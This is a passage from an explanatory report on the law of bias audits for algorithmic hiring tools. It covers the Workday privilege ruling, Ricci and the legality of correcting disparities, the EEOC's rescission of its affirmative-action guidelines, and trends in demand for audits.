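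Companies usually compromise by having lawyers run the audit, so that lawyer-client privilege keeps the results out of court. Workday did this, and on May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make it hand over the data, code and results of its bias tests. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, her reasons were that Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the tests were done for legal advice and not for business, and Workday had not given the data to a regulator.

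The plaintiffs replied that privilege protects conversations with lawyers, not facts, and that having a lawyer in charge doesn't turn engineers' work into legal advice. Beeler ruled that raw applicant data are not privileged, but that a lawyer's choices about which data to test and how to compare them are, because they can reveal legal thinking. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* describes this distinction in detail. The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising its testing in a fact sheet and by showing some test data to an outside auditor. Neither argument succeeded, and Lin upheld the decision on June 24.

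Beeler also refused to order Workday to produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday has no legal right to demand that data from them. Some of the customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it. The plaintiffs did get Workday's own EEO-1 reports, since Workday uses the same tools to hire its staff. If the EEOC abolishes the form, future plaintiffs won't have those reports either.

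Houston Harbaugh, which defends employers, presents the ruling as a roadmap for other companies. It advises them to involve lawyers from the start and to keep this testing separate from any legally required audit. A routine compliance audit, like those in New York, probably isn't privileged. The firm also warns that a company can't tell a court that its tests found no bias and then refuse to show them. Privilege is therefore hard to combine with California's regulations, because an employer that wants credit for its testing has to disclose it, including parts it would prefer to keep private.

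As a result, the public may see a compliance audit with one pooled table while the company's lawyers keep a more thorough audit confidential. Applicants could still benefit if secrecy makes companies more willing to look for problems and fix them, but nobody outside the company can check whether that happens.

### Whether fixing a disparity is discrimination

A client that finds a disparity may worry that correcting it is illegal too. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance, because members of some other group lose out. For example, if an employer always interviews 50 people and stops penalizing employment gaps, some applicants gain interviews and others lose them.

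The leading case is the Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano*. The fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a promotion exam because White firefighters had done better than others. The Court held that this was unlawful because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking that using the results would make it liable for disparate impact.

The main answer comes from the same decision, in which the Court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. The firefighters had studied for an exam and passed it, and the city then took away the benefit. Someone who applies for a job next year has no claim to be scored by this year's model. The law professor Pauline Kim similarly argues that developers of algorithms always choose among many possible models and that nobody is entitled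 to a particular one. Title VII also makes employers liable for refusing a less discriminatory alternative, so it would be strange if adopting one because it is less discriminatory were always illegal.

Much therefore depends on what the employer changes, and when:

| Change | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Adding points or lowering the pass mark for one race or sex | Title VII has expressly banned this since 1991 |
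| Discarding results because of race after people have taken the test | Unlawful without a strong basis in evidence |
| Dropping a feature for everyone, before using the tool, to reduce a racial disparity | Probably lawful under *Ricci*, but discrimination according to the Office of Legal Counsel |
| Dropping a feature for everyone because it doesn't predict performance | The safest option |

Pymetrics' practice of retraining or abandoning any model that fell below the four-fifths threshold belongs in the third row. The Justice Department's view of such changes is more a prediction of how the Supreme Court will rule than a statement of settled law. For support, the opinion cites a 2026 voting rights decision about government actors and Justice Alito's dissent from the Court's refusal to hear a school admissions case. It also acknowledges that *Ricci* left the constitutional question open.

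Employers have less official protection than before. On June 30, 2026, the EEOC voted to rescind its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, which had allowed employers to act on an analysis showing adverse impact. AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action*, another law firm's advice, explains that voluntary plans did not become illegal, but employers can no longer rely on the guidelines as a safe harbour. The Supreme Court decisions that permitted some such plans still stand, as J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes. The practical lesson for most clients is to look for features that are both unfair and useless, and to write down why they are useless.

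### Whether demand has changed

There is very little independent evidence on whether companies have bought more or fewer audits since 2025. In Bloomberg Government's June 2026 report, labour economists said they had noticed fewer new clients in recent years for broad statistical audits of pay, promotion and screening. The report suggests that the change in federal policy may already be affecting some employers' attitudes and that dropping audits also saves money. Dubravka Tosic, an economist at Berkeley Research Group, argued that companies still need to collect the data because they use documentation to fight lawsuits.

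Stefanie Camfield, a lawyer at the human resources company Engage PEO, had not noticed a major shift. She tells clients that courts are unlikely to hear disputes over many of today's decisions until after Trump has left office, when enforcement may be stricter. Sama Agrawal, an economist at the consultancy EmployStats, had seen more interest in analyses that combine race, sex and age, including from employers who want to know how their practices affect White men.

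All of these people sell or advise on this kind of work, which makes the reports of falling demand a little more believable, since consultants have no obvious reason to advertise a shortage of clients. But they were talking about audits of whole workforces, and demand for audits of algorithms could be moving differently. Published New York audits can't show whether it is, because the law requires them, and companies keep many voluntary audits confidential under legal privilege. The legal changes suggest that demand has probably weakened most among lenders that make unsecured loans, who have lost a federal reason to test, and held up better among hiring vendors, who have seen Workday sued.
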